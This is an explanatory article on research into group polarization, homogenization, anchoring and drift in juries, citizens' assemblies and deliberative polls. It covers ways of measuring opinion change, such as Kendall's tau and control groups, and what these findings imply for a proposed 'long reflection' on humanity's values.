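# What juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls show about controlling drift and polarization in group reasoning

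## Deliberation formats, group polarization and the idea of a long reflection

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the arguments and evidence for competing choices before they judge or decide. Juries, parliaments, church councils and hospital ethics boards all do it. Thinkers from Aristotle to John Rawls have recommended it because a group can pool what its members know. Many psychologists studied how discussion changes people's views in the 1960s, and political scientists and lawyers joined them later. Their experiments show that discussion can change views for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments, such as who takes part, the briefing papers, who speaks first, the voting rule and the number of hours.

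Courts and governments have reason to care about this because juries send people to prison and some governments ask randomly selected citizens for advice on laws. It also matters to a few philosophers who propose that humanity, once it is safe from extinction, should spend a very long time thinking about what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. If the seating plan can bias the conclusions of a weekend meeting, something similar might bias the conclusions of that long reflection.

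### The four settings

Nearly all the evidence comes from four kinds of group, which differ in ways that matter later.

| Setting | Usual size | Usual length | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | Several hundred people, in small groups | A weekend | Discuss policy proposals with a moderator, briefing papers and expert panels | Private survey answers before and after; no group decision |
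| Citizens' assembly | From a few dozen people to about 200 | Several meetings over weeks or months | Learn about a public issue and discuss remedies | A vote on recommendations |
| Jury or mock jury | Six to twelve people | Hours to days; often an hour or two for a mock jury | Decide guilt, liability or damages | One verdict, often unanimous |
| Laboratory group | About three to six people | Minutes to an hour or two | Answer questions that the experimenter sets | A group answer, private answers, or both |

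James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, describes America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions but stayed at home. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 on arrival, then stayed in the same small group throughout the weekend, including at meals. Each group had to agree on questions for a panel of experts. At the end everyone filled in the survey again, and comparing the participants with the control group let the researchers separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news.

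A citizens' assembly must produce a result that its members endorse. The British Columbia assembly of 2004 studied the province's voting system for most of a year, and its proposal went to a referendum. Other bodies of randomly selected citizens are smaller and quicker. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* reports that such designs involve 25 to 400 participants and last from a few days to several weeks. The German "planning cells" are at the small end, with 25 people who rank possible courses of action on a local or national question.

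Real juries deliberate in private, and each hears a different case. Researchers therefore use mock juries, in which volunteers hear a simulated case and deliberate to a verdict. This lets researchers give the same case to dozens of groups, change a single rule between them and record every word, but the verdicts have no real consequences. Laboratory groups give up even more realism for control, with strangers given an invented problem and less than an afternoon to solve it.

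### Four things that can happen to a group's views

**Group polarization** is the shift of a group's average view, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. For example, neighbors who mildly favor a speed bump might hold a meeting and end up wanting the street closed to cars. In ordinary speech, a polarized group has split into two camps, but here the members move in the same direction and usually end up closer together. A more "extreme" view is one nearer the end of the experimenter's scale, with no moral judgment implied.

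In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), the law professor Cass Sunstein separates the shift in a group's joint decision from the shift in its members' private opinions, a distinction that many studies blur. The two shifts usually occur together, but a unanimity rule could pull the joint decision toward the most stubborn members while private opinions stay the same. A jury's verdict records only the joint decision, and a deliberative poll records only private opinions.

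**Homogenization** is a decrease in the spread of views within a group, whether or not the average changes. For example, six friends planning a vacation might start with budgets between $300 and $1,500 and, after an hour of discussion, all name a figure near $800, though the average may not have changed.

**Anchoring** is the influence of a first number or proposal on later judgments, even when it carries no information. Somebody at a fair glances at a jar of candy and calls out "a thousand", and the guesses that follow are higher than if he had called out "a hundred".

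**Drift** is a gradual change in a group's views caused by procedure or social pressure rather than by reasons its members would endorse on full consideration. For example, a parents' committee might loosen the school's phone rule a little every term because the one member who objects has grown tired of objecting, and end up with a rule that nobody ever argued for.

Researchers can measure polarization, homogenization and anchoring with a questionnaire. Drift is harder to measure because it is defined by reference to a person's full-consideration attitude, the view they would hold with unlimited information and thought, which nobody can observe. A group can polarize without drifting if good arguments made it more extreme, and it may drift without any visible movement if it stays in the middle because nobody dared to speak. Marina Lindell, who studies deliberation, notes that moderation is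 normally considered the desirable outcome of deliberation. Moderation is convenient as a standard, but it is a poor test of whether a group reasoned well. Sunstein himself thinks group polarization probably helped fuel the movement against slavery.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

Before 1961 most social psychologists expected groups to be cautious. The common view, according to Eliaz, Ray and Razin in *Choice Shifts in Groups* (2006), was that a group would favor compromise over what its bolder members wanted. James Stoner, a master's student in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). He used twelve hypothetical life situations that psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had written to study individuals. An item of this type describes a writer of cheap westerns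 who could give up her steady income to attempt a serious novel. The respondent marks the lowest chance of success, from one in ten upward, at which she should try.

Stoner's subjects were male graduate students of industrial management. They answered alone, then discussed the items in groups and agreed on unanimous answers. Twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward greater risk, accepting worse odds than their median member had accepted beforehand. The students' private opinions also shifted toward risk. Psychologists named the effect the "risky shift" and later published more than 300 studies of it.

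One early explanation, which a University of Sussex teaching exercise summarizes, was that each member of a group feels less responsible for the result, so that nobody in particular takes the blame if things turn out badly. Trouble came from items on which groups turned cautious. Frode Nordhøy reported such shifts in 1962, and Stoner did so himself in 1968. Groups grew more careful, for example, about whether a couple should marry and whether a man with severe abdominal pain should board his plane. Thinner responsibility ought to make people bolder about those choices too. (Eliaz and his co-authors later built a model in which one bias in how people weigh bad outcomes yields both kinds of shift, depending on what the rest of the group is likely to choose.)

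In Stoner's data, the largest shifts toward risk came on items where the students had leaned strongly toward risk before discussion, and items that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. The direction and strength of the starting lean predicted the direction and size of the shift. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of a group that rates a sales forecast from zero ("impossible") to eight ("certain"). If the median answer before discussion is six, the group will usually settle on seven; if it is three, on two.

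The effect Stoner found also occurs on topics other than risk. In 1969 the French researchers Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had students discuss the French president, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they disliked. Both attitudes grew stronger, and the researchers called the effect group polarization. Sunstein lists later studies that found it in discussions of race, architecture, guilt and innocence, obscure facts, and the attractiveness of people in photographs. Psychologists mostly explain it in two ways: members of a group that already leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and they want the others to think well of them.

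### Sunstein's law and Fishkin's polls

Sunstein applied this psychological research to arguments about democracy. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) calls polarization the conventional consequence of group deliberation. He asks why we should suppose that deliberation improves people's views if it simply pushes them further in the direction they already leaned. His 2000 essay concludes that, where social pressure and a narrow range of arguments produce the shift, "there is little reason for great confidence in the effects of deliberation". In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) still describes a move to a more extreme position as the typical result.

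Juries are Sunstein's main example from outside the laboratory. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, Sunstein (2007) expects a jury that leans toward acquittal to acquit, and concedes that the film, in which a lone holdout wins over the other eleven, seems to defy that logic. Awards of damages move further than verdicts can. Sunstein studied punitive damages, the sums juries add to punish a defendant, with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* (Sunstein 2002) reports that in 27 percent of cases the jury's award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had chosen before deliberating.

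He still favors deliberation in mixed groups, but he also wants some like-minded ones, because people of low status often fall silent in mixed company and need somewhere to work out what they think. He recommends that the like-minded groups regularly meet their opponents.

Fishkin argues that the outcome depends on how organizers build the discussion, and that people who deliberate under good conditions do not usually go to extremes. Some of the results that Sunstein quotes from Fishkin's polls support this. In an English poll on crime, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. In an American poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36 to 57 percent, so a minority view became the majority view, which is the reverse of polarization. Other results followed Sunstein's law of group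 polarization. Support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support, already at 70 percent, rose to 85 percent.

Sunstein accepted these results from the start and offered reasons for them. Fishkin's participants never vote as a group, so nobody has to agree to a common position. A moderator keeps the discussion open. Random selection brings together people with many views, and the briefing papers supply arguments for both sides that the participants might not have thought of. Deliberative polls combine all these features, so it is hard to tell which one produces the results. Mixed membership cannot be enough by itself, because the juries in the damages study were also mixed and their awards still rose.

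Sunstein expects balanced briefing papers to shrink large majorities and push both sides toward 50 percent, and he sees this in many of the deliberative polls. But if 80 percent of people hold a view that they would still hold on full consideration, a booklet that gives each side equal space could move them away from it, and the organizers would record the change as healthy moderation.

Sunstein and Fishkin also use "polarization" to mean different things. For Sunstein, it is the movement of a whole group along a scale. Fishkin and his colleagues wrote about America in One Room as a possible remedy for partisan polarization, the distance between Republicans and Democrats. Suppose five Democrats rate a proposal 9 out of 10 and five Republicans rate it 4, for an average of 6.5. After a weekend of deliberation, the Democrats still say 9 and the Republicans say 6. The gap between the parties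 has narrowed from five points to three, but the group's average has risen to 7.5, further in the direction it already leaned. Fishkin could report less polarization and Sunstein more, and both would be right. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes opinions reorganizing after deliberation in other ways that the standard measures may miss.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In his strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low, then holds the Long Reflection, and then achieves its potential (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security?*). The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces his account of the reflection, which aims for a final answer to the question of which kind of future is best.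 That answer might be the true one, if moral questions have one, or otherwise whatever people came to agree on through "an ideal process of reflection". If reason cannot settle every dispute, Ord would look for the best way to reconcile the remaining views. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before taking any major irreversible step.

William MacAskill, the other philosopher who has done most to promote the idea, describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one kind of "viatopia", a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In interviews he has imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, and at one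 point a million. The online entry *Long reflection* records the objection that some of the irreversible decisions meant for the reflection may have to be made before it takes place.

MacAskill has also suggested that AI systems could work on moral philosophy, present arguments to people and perhaps devise new experiences for them to learn from, while people kept the judgment about right and wrong or handed it over only very gradually. He thought it reckless to tell a powerful AI to find out what is right and then do it.

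Both philosophers have reason to worry about procedure. Ord's fallback answer is whatever an *ideal* process would converge on, so a process that steers people through its voting rule or speaking order gives a different answer. MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia include deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. He has also said that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to agree, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. But agreement is an unreliable sign of truth, because groups homogenize. If members of a reflection agree because disagreement was uncomfortable, their agreement is no evidence that they have found the truth. Their conclusion could also be permanent, unlike a law that a legislature can repeal or a verdict that can be appealed.

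The experiments are much shorter than a long reflection would be. Laboratory groups talk for minutes, deliberative polls run for days, and a citizens' assembly may last some months. The long reflection that Ord and MacAskill describe would last for centuries or far longer, so most of the people who finished it would not have been there when it began, and machines might supply many of the arguments. Even if AI help cut it to a few years, it would run far longer than a citizens' assembly. Sunstein predicted from short studies that like-minded people who meet regularly, without sustained exposure to competing views, would be even more likely to make extreme movements. A shift of one point in an afternoon might build up over a hundred meetings, or it might fade before the next one.

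## Measuring whether a group has drifted

An organizer cannot measure drift directly, but can keep records that rule out some explanations for a change of opinion. A show of hands at the end of a meeting is a poor record because it leaves out the views people arrived with, and some members may raise a hand only because their neighbors did.

### What to record

Members should state their views privately, as numbers on a scale, before the discussion and again after it. The organizer needs to match each person's two answers, because an average can stay the same while half the members move up and half move down. A control group should answer the same questions on the same dates, because the questionnaire itself can change people's answers. The analysis should report the spread of the answers as well as their average.

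A third questionnaire partway through can show when people changed their minds. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues put 1,173 Americans into online groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy on a seven-point scale before and after this activity, and again after the discussion.

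Between the first rating and the last, the average participant moved nearly the same amount in all three conditions: 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary writing and 0.79 with the video. But by the middle rating, taken before the groups met, chatbot users had already moved 0.42 points and video watchers 0.24. The video watchers then moved more during the discussion. With only the first and last questionnaires, the researchers would have attributed the earlier changes to the discussion. Even the first questionnaire came slightly late, because participants had already read a neutral summary of the policy. The results therefore leave out any effect of the summary.

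An organizer who adds a questionnaire midway through the discussion should keep the results secret, because public votes might push members toward whichever side seems to be winning. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) reports that some deliberative polls include such a questionnaire, but that participants never learn how the others answered.

### Full-consideration attitudes

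Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues define a person's full-consideration attitude as the one most closely aligned with that person's own values and interests. They place every attitude on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favor), and call an attitude more "appropriate" the closer it is to the full-consideration attitude. Suppose a driver rates a proposed toll road at 0.9 but would rate it at 0.6 after unlimited study. The appropriateness of her present view is 1 minus the gap of 0.3, or 0.7. If discussion moves her rating to 0.7, its appropriateness rises to 0.9.

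A move toward an extreme can be an improvement if something had kept people's views too moderate. According to Luskin and colleagues, like-minded neighborhoods, selective media and social inequality pull opinions toward the ends of the scale before people join a discussion, while inattention and ignorance hold opinions near the middle. For example, most people in a town might rate a plan to replace the lead water pipes at 0.55 because they have never thought about it. If they spend a day learning what lead does to children and end at 0.85, the group has polarized strongly, but its members are probably closer to what they would think after unlimited study. In a town where partisan news had already pushed everyone to 0.95, good deliberation might bring the average down.

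Luskin and colleagues therefore look for a pattern across many groups. If people mostly seek approval and avoid disagreement, they expect groups to converge, go to extremes and follow their better-off members again and again. If people mostly weigh the arguments, the direction should vary from issue to issue and the average effects should be close to zero. (In the 21 deliberative polls they pooled, the averages were close to zero even though the typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale.)

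This test depends on the outward and inward forces being about equally strong. If a set of polls covered only dull subjects that people had ignored, honest deliberation would produce polarization nearly every time and so fail the test. Social pressure could also produce a passing result if it pushed some groups outward and others toward a middle position that seemed polite. The test is of little use for judging a single committee, because one group can move in any direction whatever the quality of its discussion.

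Another approach is to choose a substitute for the unobservable standard. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, treat the opinion changes in past deliberative polls as an example of legitimate influence and compare other influences with them. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI chatbots. Three quarters discussed a policy topic from an earlier poll, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The policy conversations tended to move average opinions in the same directions as the polls had, and the travel conversations did not. Comparing only the averages would have missed a difference in the spread of opinions, which fell by 0.13 points on a 0 to 10 scale in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations. That rise was not clearly larger than the change in the control group.

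The substitute is only as good as the polls. If balanced briefing papers pull large majorities toward the middle, as Sunstein expects, the standard already contains some drift. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a chatbot and a deliberative poll may produce the same change by quite different means, and do not want developers to train AI systems to match the polls.

### Three formulas

Luskin and colleagues summarize a group's movement on an issue with three numbers. In their formulas, mean1 and mean2 are the group's average attitudes before and after discussion, and s1 and s2 are the corresponding standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are.

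- **Homogenization:** H = s1 − s2
- **Polarization:** P = (mean2 − mean1) × S, where S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below
- **Domination:** D = (mean2 − mean1) × R, where R is +1 if the socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below

H is positive when the spread shrinks, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a group that starts with half its members at 0 and half at 1 ends in complete agreement. P is positive when the average moves toward the nearer end of the scale. D is positive when the average moves toward the advantaged members' starting view. The researchers counted men, people with more education than the median participant, and people with higher incomes as advantaged.

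The formulas produce some odd results near the midpoint. A group that moves from 0.51 to 0.9 has a P of +0.39, while a group that moves from 0.49 to 0.9 has a P of −0.41, so the first counts as polarized and the second as moderated, although they started almost together and finished in the same place. P is undefined for a group that starts at exactly 0.5. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 also counts as moderated, although it ends farther from the midpoint than it started.

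D measures only the direction of movement. The richer members may have talked over everyone else or known more about the subject, or the whole group may have moved for a reason unrelated to them.

### Who changed places with whom

H, P and D all leave out who moved where. Suppose five people discuss a proposal, and consider two ways the discussion might end.

| Person | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
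|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Carla | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Dev | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Ella | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The final answers are the same five numbers in both cases, so P is 0.08 and H is about 0.085 in both. D is also the same, at +0.08 if Dev and Ella are the advantaged members and −0.08 if Ana and Ben are.

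But the two discussions were very different. In case A, every person moved 60 percent of the way from their first answer to a point near 0.83, so their order stayed the same. In case B, Ana went from the most doubtful member to the most enthusiastic, while Ella dropped from first place to third.

Kendall's rank correlation, usually written with the Greek letter tau, measures this difference. Take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who was more in favor before the discussion is still more in favor afterward. Subtract the number of pairs that reversed from the number that kept their order, and divide by the total number of pairs:

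tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs reversed) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In case A, all ten pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. In case B, four pairs keep their order and six reverse, so tau is (4 − 6) ÷ 10, or −0.2. Tau stays at 1 if everyone moves up by the same amount or is squeezed toward the same point, and a lower tau means more opinion mixing.

Mohak Goyal and his colleagues, who proposed this measure for deliberation in *Beyond Polarization*, regard low mixing as consistent with conformity and high mixing as a sign that people reconsidered. That is a reasonable first guess, but each case could have another explanation. The five people in case A may all have learned the same important fact and adjusted sensibly. In case B, a persistent neighbor may have worn Ana down, or she may have misread the scale the second time.

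### What happens when people only answer twice

Goyal and his colleagues tested the measure on two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, covered 32 countries and had 71 opinion questions. The 2023 poll, on AI chatbots, covered four countries and had 44. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10. Control groups answered the same questions twice but received no briefing papers and joined no discussion.

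| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance fell | 61% | 97% | 91% | 98% |

Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022, tau was 0.296 among controls and 0.248 among participants, which means that about 65 and 62 of every 100 pairs, respectively, kept their order. In 2023 the figures were about 69 and 66. So most of the reshuffling also happened among people who discussed nothing, and deliberation reversed only about three more pairs in every 100. The high percentages of questions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same people answered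 all the questions and an unusual sample would affect many of them at once.

The controls also converged. Variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell on almost every question, either because the researchers asked it a second time or because of something that happened between the two surveys. Survey researchers call the effect of repeated questioning "panel conditioning". Random error of a constant size would not explain the fall, since the second answers would be as scattered as the first. Perhaps people thought about the questions in the meantime or learned how to use the scale. On Luskin's 0 to 1 scale, if the standard deviation starts at 0.3, the median fall in the 2022 control group amounts to an H of about 0.01 without any discussion.

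Without a control group, the researchers in 2022 would have reported that deliberation brought people slightly closer together, since the median variance fell by 4 percent. But the participants kept more of their disagreement than the controls did, and on 39 percent of the questions they ended further apart than they began.

The effect of repeated questioning varies, so organizers cannot subtract a standard allowance for it. When NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, repeated a survey with the same panel almost a year later, the variance hardly changed and the answers became neither more extreme nor more moderate. Members of a standing panel are used to surveys, and a year is long enough to forget earlier answers. Each deliberation therefore needs its own control group, surveyed at the same interval as the participants.

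### Mixing that is only noise

If everyone filled in the second questionnaire at random, tau would be close to zero and the group would appear to have rethought everything. Some real answers are close to random. The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for opinions that people give in surveys but do not really hold. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 17.4 percent of the control group changed their rating of a policy after watching an unrelated seven-minute video, and 6.4 percent switched between being for, against and neutral.

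Smith and Stephenson point out in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* that survey researchers repeat questions for two purposes, to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. Two answers from one person cannot distinguish error from change. If Ben says 6 in March and 8 in April, he may have changed his mind, or his answers may vary from 5 to 9 on any given day.

Noise also makes people look more moderate. Somebody who marks 10 partly by accident will probably mark something lower the next time. Goyal and his colleagues measure moderation by the correlation between people's first answers and how much those answers later change, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means movement toward the middle. Completely random answers would give about 0.71. The 2022 participants scored 0.591 and their controls 0.582, so deliberation softened strong views very little beyond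 what would have happened without it.

A control group removes the effect of noise only if deliberation leaves the amount of noise unchanged. Participants tired after a long event might answer more carelessly than people at home, which would lower tau. Informed participants might answer more consistently, which would raise tau and hide some real reconsideration. Tau also leaves out anyone who arrived without an opinion, because the calculation requires a number from both surveys. In 2022 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among participants, but only from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among controls, so deliberation gave some people views they had not held before.

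Transcripts provide a further check. In a third event, 617 participants from 38 American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 small groups. Goyal and his colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 of their statements for support, justification and novelty. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, by 1.6 points on the 0 to 10 opinion scale for each additional point of average support on a 0 to 2 scale. Members who said nothing on a topic also moved, by about 1.2 points. Better-justified statements went with larger shifts, but novel ones made no detectable difference.

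The changes in opinion lined up with what people said in the room, which pure noise would not do, so at least some of the movement was real. It is less clear that people were reconsidering their views. The event had no control group, and the briefing papers may have influenced both what people said and how they answered afterward. Hearing many people support a position can also persuade through social pressure. The model's test for justification was whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid story could score as well as a sound argument.

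### Scales with ends

The questionnaire's scale can also make a group appear to become more extreme when its members are only converging on their own average. On a scale from −3 ("strongly disagree") to +3 ("strongly agree"), a person with an extremely strong opinion and a person with a fairly strong one may both tick +3. If both become a little more moderate, they may still tick +3, and the researcher will record no change. But if another member moves from 0 to +1, the researcher records the whole shift, so the group's measured average rises.

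Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, demonstrates the problem on the 1969 French study of students' attitudes to their president. He assumes that the students' underlying opinions followed a bell curve whose average stayed at 1.2 after the discussion while its spread shrank from 2.5 to 1.09. When he sorts these opinions into the questionnaire's seven response options, the recorded average rises from 0.9 to 1.2, matching the published result.

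Turner applied this method to 60 results from ten well-known studies and found that convergence alone could have produced 55 of them, including five of the six from a Colorado experiment on like-minded groups. He calls these results "plausibly false" rather than false. His method finds a pair of spreads that would reproduce the published averages, but it does not show that the participants' opinions had those spreads. It also assumes that opinions can be more extreme than the last box on the questionnaire. If nobody's opinion is stronger than "strongly agree", the scale does not cut off any opinions.

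The two studies with the lowest rates of plausibly false results, 50 and 67 percent, both used 18-point scales, which perhaps left more room at the ends. Turner recommends ordered probit models, which treat each tick as a range of possible opinions instead of an exact number. He could not apply them to the old experiments because the original answers were not available.

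## Choosing who deliberates together

After preparing the questionnaires, an organizer must decide who sits with whom. Suppose 60 people have agreed to discuss a new city tax, and 40 of them lean in favor. The organizer can assign people to tables by lot, spread the opponents evenly across the tables, or give each side its own room. The usual objection to separate rooms is group polarization, the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme. How serious that objection is depends on why the groups shift.

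### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

According to the persuasive-arguments explanation, each person knows a few of the arguments that exist on an issue, and those few determine where the person stands. During a discussion, people mostly voice arguments that support their own view. In a group that leans one way, the argument pool (the set of arguments voiced) therefore leans the same way, and members hear new reasons for what they already believed.

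In a hypothetical group of four neighbors who want the library to open on Sundays, each knows three arguments for it and one against, and together they know six for and two against. If they share only the arguments in favor, each goes home knowing six for and one against, so the ratio rises from 3:1 to 6:1. If they also share their doubts, each goes home knowing six for and two against, and the ratio stays at 3:1. The neighbors in this example become more extreme only when they keep their doubts to themselves.

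The other main explanation, social comparison, concerns reputation. Many people like to think they are somewhat better than average on whatever their group values. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". Five members of a cycling club might each rate a car-free downtown at 7 out of 10 and think they are the keenest. When they discover that the others also say 7, each moves to 8 to stay ahead, although nobody has heard a new reason.

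A simpler kind of social pressure can also raise a group's average. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed experiments and noticed that shifts occurred mainly in groups that began with a majority on one side of the scale and a minority on the other. They proposed that much of the effect comes from the minority joining the majority. If five people start at 7 and two at 3, the average is about 5.9. If the two give in and say 7, the average rises to 7 and the group has polarized, although the other five haven't moved.

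### Which explanation the evidence favors

Either new arguments or comparison with others can be enough to make group members more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, cite experiments in which people became more extreme after receiving new arguments without learning where the other members stood. In other experiments, people became more extreme after seeing only how the others had answered, with no discussion.

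The psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur nevertheless thought that arguments alone could explain polarization. Sanders and Baron replied that arguments only make it easier for people to move in the direction that social comparison already pushes them. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur answered that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

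They also found that the two explanations make opposite predictions when half of a group favors a proposal and half opposes it. If members mainly compare themselves with people on their own side, each half should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. If members mainly respond to arguments, each half should hear reasons it was missing and the gap should shrink. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments that tested this with 455 undergraduates. The gap shrank a great deal, and the usual movement toward an extreme also appeared but was much smaller. The gap shrank least on popular topics, as the argument explanation would predict, since people have already heard most of the arguments about those. But the gap would also have shrunk if the halves had compromised to avoid a quarrel.

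In their classic 1976 review, *The Group Polarization Phenomenon*, David Myers and Helmut Lamm treated shared information and social comparison as the leading explanations for polarization. Daniel Isenberg concluded in another classic review, a 1986 meta-analysis of later experiments, that both contribute and that the arguments members share usually have the larger effect.

In the college event that Goyal and his colleagues analyzed in the recent paper *Beyond Polarization*, new arguments did not move people detectably more than familiar ones. This fits poorly with the argument explanation, which holds that people move because they hear reasons they did not know.

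Brauer and colleagues suggest that hearing oneself repeat an opinion is a third cause, one that does not depend on hearing anything new. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, such as national health care or cuts in the military budget. The students talked only in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds at a time on an assigned issue. A schedule determined how often each student stated a view on an issue (from zero to six times) and, separately, how often he or she heard somebody else's. Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments, and a second study confirmed this by telling some groups to reuse arguments and others to avoid it.

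The three causes call for different remedies. A briefing paper or a newcomer can supply missing arguments, but neither will do much about members competing to seem the most committed. Keeping their ratings secret weakens that competition. If repetition is the problem, a moderator can ask people for something nobody has said yet.

### The Colorado experiment

The best-known experiment on enclaves, which are discussion groups whose members all start on the same side, took place in Colorado. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) divided 63 people, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, into ten like-minded groups. The groups discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with 15 minutes for each issue and instructions to seek a consensus. Participants also recorded their own opinions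 anonymously, before and after, on a ten-point scale.

Each of the ten groups discussed three issues, and in 26 of the 30 discussions the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. The average gap between the two cities grew from 4.59 to 6.24 points, out of a possible 9. Opinion within groups also became more uniform, with the median spread falling from 1.17 to 0.69. The anonymous answers moved as well, so participants were doing more than going along with a joint statement.

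The size of the shift is uncertain, because these groups converged and Turner's objection about bounded scales applies to most of their results. Each group held three of the 30 discussions, so the discussions are not 30 independent tests.

A larger problem is that the researchers formed no mixed groups, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from putting like-minded people together. Mixed groups given 15 minutes and told to agree might also have converged, though on a different position. The researchers also gave participants no neutral briefing, which could have supplied arguments that a group of Boulder liberals was unlikely to think of. Like-minded company, missing information and pressure to agree all pushed in the same direction. Schkade and colleagues recognized that outside administrators or independent information might weaken the effect or change its direction.

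### Finland: the same briefing for like-minded and mixed groups

Finnish researchers compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, a comparison the Colorado experiment lacked. In early 2012 they surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku about immigration, combining 14 questions into an index from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and invited 366 volunteers from the two sides to a one-day event, and 207 came. The researchers randomly assigned them to 15 like-minded groups and 11 mixed groups. Each mixed group had four people from each side. Another 369 volunteers only filled in the surveys.

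Both kinds of group followed the same procedure. Everyone saw a short factual presentation that left out contentious statistics, such as those on crime. A trained moderator then read out rules about respecting other views and giving reasons, and the groups talked for about four hours, including lunch. The participants never learned which kind of group they were in.

| Average change on the 14-point index | People critical of immigration | People favorable to immigration |
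|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | +1.8 | No significant change |
| Like-minded groups | +0.67 | Slight rise, barely significant |
| Survey only | +0.49 | −0.51 |

The researchers expected the like-minded critics to become more critical, but the critics became more permissive. The researchers concluded that good procedure can prevent the harm that enclaves might do.

The bottom row of the table makes that conclusion less secure. The critics who stayed at home also became more permissive, by 0.49 points, so the like-minded discussion added only about 0.18. Noise in the first answers probably explains some of this movement, since the researchers had chosen people who scored far from the middle. Discussion in a mixed group added about 1.3 points for the critics.

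The pattern was different among people favorable to immigration. Those who stayed at home moved half a point toward the middle. Those who deliberated with like-minded supporters moved slightly away from it, so they ended more than half a point further out than they probably would have without the discussion. This looks like group polarization, though weaker than in Colorado. It appeared in one of the two kinds of enclave, even with a briefing, a moderator and discussion rules.

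The supporters who became more extreme were the moderate ones who learned little. The average score on ten factual questions about immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent, with similar gains in every kind of group. Supporters in like-minded groups who improved on the quiz did not polarize, while those who did not improve became more permissive. Critics who learned more did not change their opinions more than other critics, so the facts in the presentation probably did not cause the shift.

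Nearly all the movement in the discussion groups was toward more permissive views. By the end of the day, 20 of the 86 critics had crossed the middle of the scale, and no supporter had crossed it the other way. Perhaps the arguments for immigration were better, or perhaps some critics felt uncomfortable defending their opinions on a university campus in front of a moderator. The answers were anonymous, and the like-minded critics kept becoming more permissive over the next three weeks, which makes pressure in the room alone a less likely explanation. But people also disapprove of anti-immigrant views outside the room, so social pressure may still have contributed.

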